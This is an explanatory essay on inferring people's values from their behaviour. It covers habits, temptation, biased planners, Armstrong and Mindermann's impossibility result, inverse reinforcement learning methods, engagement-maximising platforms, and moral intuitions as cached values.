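| Share of passes decided by habit | Inferred value of a sweet (u) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
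| 0.75 | −1.39 |

Her refusal helps the modeller choose between the rows if being asked makes her stop and think. The first row gives a 20% chance that she refuses and the last gives 80%, so a single refusal favours the last row by four to one. But she may love sweets and have refused because someone was watching, in which case the modeller should trust the passes rather than her answer.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a way to give some evidence more weight. A robot learns one reward from two sets of human demonstrations, but treats people as more reliable about a feature after asking them to attend to it. For the sweets, this could mean setting β to 0.1 for the passes and 1 for the answer. The best estimate of u is then −0.76.

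This works less well for habits because, unlike random error, a habit pushes choices the same way every time. If the woman passes the bowl 100 times, takes 80 sweets and still refuses once, the same calculation gives u = 8.5. So a model that treats habit as noise can become more wrong as it collects more data. A model with a separate term for habit can avoid this.

What we can infer about her values from the passes also depends on what habits are. If a habit is a cached value, she probably enjoyed the sweets at some point. If it comes from repetition alone, as some of the evidence suggests, we can infer little more than that she has often taken sweets before.

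### Learning from people who give in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, accounted for false beliefs and temptation when inferring people's preferences from their choices. Their example is someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about their values.

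The team represented temptation by dividing the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, then changes their mind on the thirtieth day and takes the $100.

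The team applied this to simulated people looking for lunch in a small town. One heads for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. Another foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs and impatience is, given the route a person took.

In one test, a simulated person ate at the doughnut shop on two days and took the long way round to the café on another. A model without temptation concluded that they preferred doughnuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, because otherwise they had little reason to avoid the doughnut shop. Of 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54% also chose the café, which isn't clearly different from an even split. This is better evidence that people find both readings plausible than that they agree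 with the model. In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café. They then saw the two routes and rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation.

Someone who gives in to the temptation of a doughnut wants it at that moment, whereas someone who reaches into a bowl of sweets out of habit while talking may not want anything from it. Outcome devaluation could help to tell the two apart. If a person has just eaten their fill of sweets, temptation should be weak, but a habit should continue.

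### Why more observation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this kind of inference has a limit. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, there is some planner that would turn that reward into that behaviour.

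It might seem that the simplest explanation should win, but some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Three of them fit the woman with the sweets, and everyone else:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless of reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

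A sensible account of her preferences and biases has to specify in detail when she errs and by how much, so it is probably more complex than any of these. Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original. For example, an observer could describe a woman who likes her friends and tries to please them as one who hates them and always chooses the actions that serve that hatred least.

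The result assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a better test of behaviour can't avoid the problem. Her refusal and her response to a devalued sweet are also behaviour, so to learn her values from them, the modeller has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, such as "people make fewer mistakes when they stop to think". People seem to share many such assumptions, which would explain how they understand one another.

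Brain recordings could make some planners much less plausible. For instance, if they showed that the woman's brain didn't represent the sweet's taste as she reached for it, they would support the claim that she acted out of habit. It would still be an assumption that habits shouldn't count as part of her values.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *From Observation to Intervention* about people who misperceive their rewards. Suppose an option gives a reward half the time, but someone notices only 60% of those rewards. She learns that it gives a reward 30% of the time. She then makes the same choices as an unbiased person whose option really does give a reward 30% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart.

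Intervening can help an observer detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer stops rewarding a person's favourite option, an unbiased person eventually abandons it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. This doesn't help with the person who misses some of her wins, because when there are no wins she sees the same losses as anyone else. Biechy and colleagues also consider only biased and unbiased learners. Someone with a value-free habit might also keep choosing the option, so a modeller who left habits out could mistake a habit for a bias.

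### Recent methods

Websites give modellers a lot of behavioural data, but clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, according to *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026). *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to open something and whose impulsive side decides how long to stay. The platform's objective is to keep her there as long as possible.

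Suppose tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and useful ones for four. If she always opens both, the platform gets more watch time by showing her the tempting ones. To change that, she has to open fewer than 40% of the tempting videos while still opening every useful one, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. She gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali shows that a small extra effort, such as clicking a button that does nothing else, can make it much easier for her to signal what she wants. The model assumes that her deliberate side is fully rational and knows her true interests, which is Muehlhauser's proposal in another form.

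*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows for planning that looks only a short way ahead. Its program combines several planners that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps. Another component learns which planner to rely on in each situation. Each planner uses a learned critic to estimate the value of what comes after its last step, so the planning still depends on stored values.

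The team tested the program on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. But the reward it inferred was consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement probably came from a better model of how people plan, not a different model of what they want. The program also doesn't model habits that ignore reward.

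*Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives simulated people more than one control system, and points out that the same act can come from a habit, a goal or both. But it generates behaviour from control systems, while a modeller of values needs to infer the control systems from behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids specifying how people make decisions by training a program on examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward, so that it learns the connection itself. Somebody still has to decide what the correct rewards are, so the normative assumption moves into the training data.

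### Are moral rules cached values?

Habits and plans can also conflict over right and wrong. In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people say it is right to divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but only a small minority say it is right to push someone in front of it to stop it, though this would also kill one person and save five.

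The psychologist Joshua Greene explained this as a conflict between controlled reasoning, which favours saving the most lives, and an emotional reaction against pushing. Cushman (2013) objected that each side requires both thought and emotion. Knowing that five is more than one doesn't move people to act unless they also care about the five, and the reaction against pushing depends on recognizing what kind of act it is. He proposed instead that the conflict is between model-free values, attached to actions such as hitting, and model-based values, attached to outcomes such as a broken nose.

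Some of his evidence comes from pretend violence. When people fired a fake gun at someone or hit a plastic doll against a table, the blood vessels in their extremities narrowed, which is a sign of aversion. Watching someone else do it didn't have this effect, and neither did similar movements that weren't violent. The participants knew nobody would be hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the action itself rather than its outcome.

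Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) asked whether people condemn harm because they dislike the action or the result. In the studies that Cushman reviews, people rated how upset they would be by harmless actions, such as stabbing an actor with a stage knife, and by harmful outcomes they hadn't caused, such as a footballer breaking his leg. How much they disliked the actions strongly predicted whether they would reject sacrificing one person to save more people, even when the two tests were two years apart, but how much they disliked the outcomes predicted this weakly or not at all.

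*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) adds innate reactions as a third influence and suggests that the three systems in effect vote. Crockett uses this to explain why people judge a death more harshly when it is the means of saving others than when it is a side effect. People tend to stop following a line of thought when it reaches something horrible. Suppose this halves the weight of everything on that branch of the plan, and each life counts as 1.

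| Case | Structure of the plan | Value without pruning | Value with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley towards one person | Five saved on one branch, one killed on another | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Drop one person through a trapdoor to stop it | One killed, and five saved as a result | −1 + 5 = 4 | 0.5 × (−1 + 5) = 2 |

Under this explanation, innate reactions can distort planning itself. A modeller who trusted a person's planned choices would then build the same distortion into the model of their values.

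Both accounts are weakest at explaining how people learn these values. Hardly anyone has learned by trial and error not to push strangers off bridges. Crockett suggests that children learn from being punished for pushing and from seeing others in distress, and that the planning system can train cached values by simulating events, as the DYNA method does. But the reaction could also be innate, and the pretend-violence experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, asks more broadly how much model-free learning explains. Many actions, such as touching a hot pan, feel bad because of past punishment, but nobody thinks they are immoral, so something else has to turn an aversion into a moral judgement.

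Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, found that people relied more on model-free learning when avoiding harm to someone else than when avoiding harm to themselves. How much they did so varied with their moral judgements. Brain signals that distinguished the two cases appeared in the thalamus and the caudate. The caudate roughly corresponds to the part of the striatum that rats need for goal-directed action, so it is not an obvious place for model-free learning.

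*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* proposes that people also learn which way of deciding to use. Four experiments tested whether the outcomes of people's earlier decisions lead them to rely more on rules or on weighing consequences. If they do, someone who follows a rule may have good evidence that following it works better than weighing the consequences herself.

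### Should people trust the intuitions they have learned?

Greene and Young (2020) describe moral thought in similar terms to Cushman, with systems that value actions and outcomes, and automatic and controlled processes that often compete. Greene concludes that an intuition people learned by trial and error is worth trusting in situations like those where they learned it. In an unfamiliar situation, he thinks, it can be as misguided as a rat's lever press for food that now makes it ill, so people should reason about the consequences instead.

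The philosopher Peter Railton defends learned intuitions. He thinks many of them come from a detailed model of the world and of other people's minds, which works quickly and without conscious reasoning. A person who can't say why pushing someone seems wrong may still be responding to something real, such as what it would be like to live among people willing to do it.

They disagree partly about facts. If an intuition comes from a model, it should change as soon as someone learns something relevant, without any new reward or punishment. The people with the fake gun seem to have had both kinds of response. Their blood vessels narrowed although they knew the gun was fake, as Greene would expect of a reaction that ignores consequences. But they also pulled the trigger, which they presumably wouldn't have done with a real gun. So some intuitions may come from a model while others don't.

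Even a cached intuition can deserve some trust, because it may summarize hundreds of occasions that the person no longer remembers, and her plan may rest on a poor guess about what will happen. Crockett makes a similar point about moral rules, which can keep people out of trouble when consequences are uncertain. Greene's argument is strongest when the modeller can point to a specific difference between the present case and the cases the person learned from.

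### What to measure

The different views of the brain would send a modeller to look for different evidence.

| View | Most informative choices | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | Those that change as soon as an outcome loses its appeal | Choices before and after devaluation |
| Habits without values | Those made before an action became routine | How often the person has already repeated the action |
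| Byrnes | Those made while thinking about the consequences | What the person has in mind, her bodily needs and her social drives |
| Millidge | Those that apply a concept such as honesty to new cases | How she uses the concept, and what she and her culture say about it |
| Herd | Those guided by the critic, with habits set aside | The critic's response to imagined outcomes, allowing for recent rewards |

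Devaluation is the most practical of these for small things like sweets, but it is hard to make someone temporarily stop valuing honesty. Herd's measure is difficult because scans of the human striatum mix the critic's output with signals arriving from the cortex. Response times may help. *Reading Cognition as Decisions Unfold in Words* (2026) describes models that use a person's choice and the time she took to infer how she reached it. A quick choice isn't necessarily a habit, though, because easy decisions are quick too.

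The modeller can also ask people what they want. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites the economist Amartya Sen's argument from the 1970s that choices alone can't reveal preferences, and that introspection and discussion are also needed. Asking is particularly useful for second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. The woman with the sweets could say whether she wishes she took fewer. On Byrnes's account, her answer may depend a good deal on how she would like other people to see her, so the modeller should also check whether she gives the same answer in private and whether she moves the bowl.
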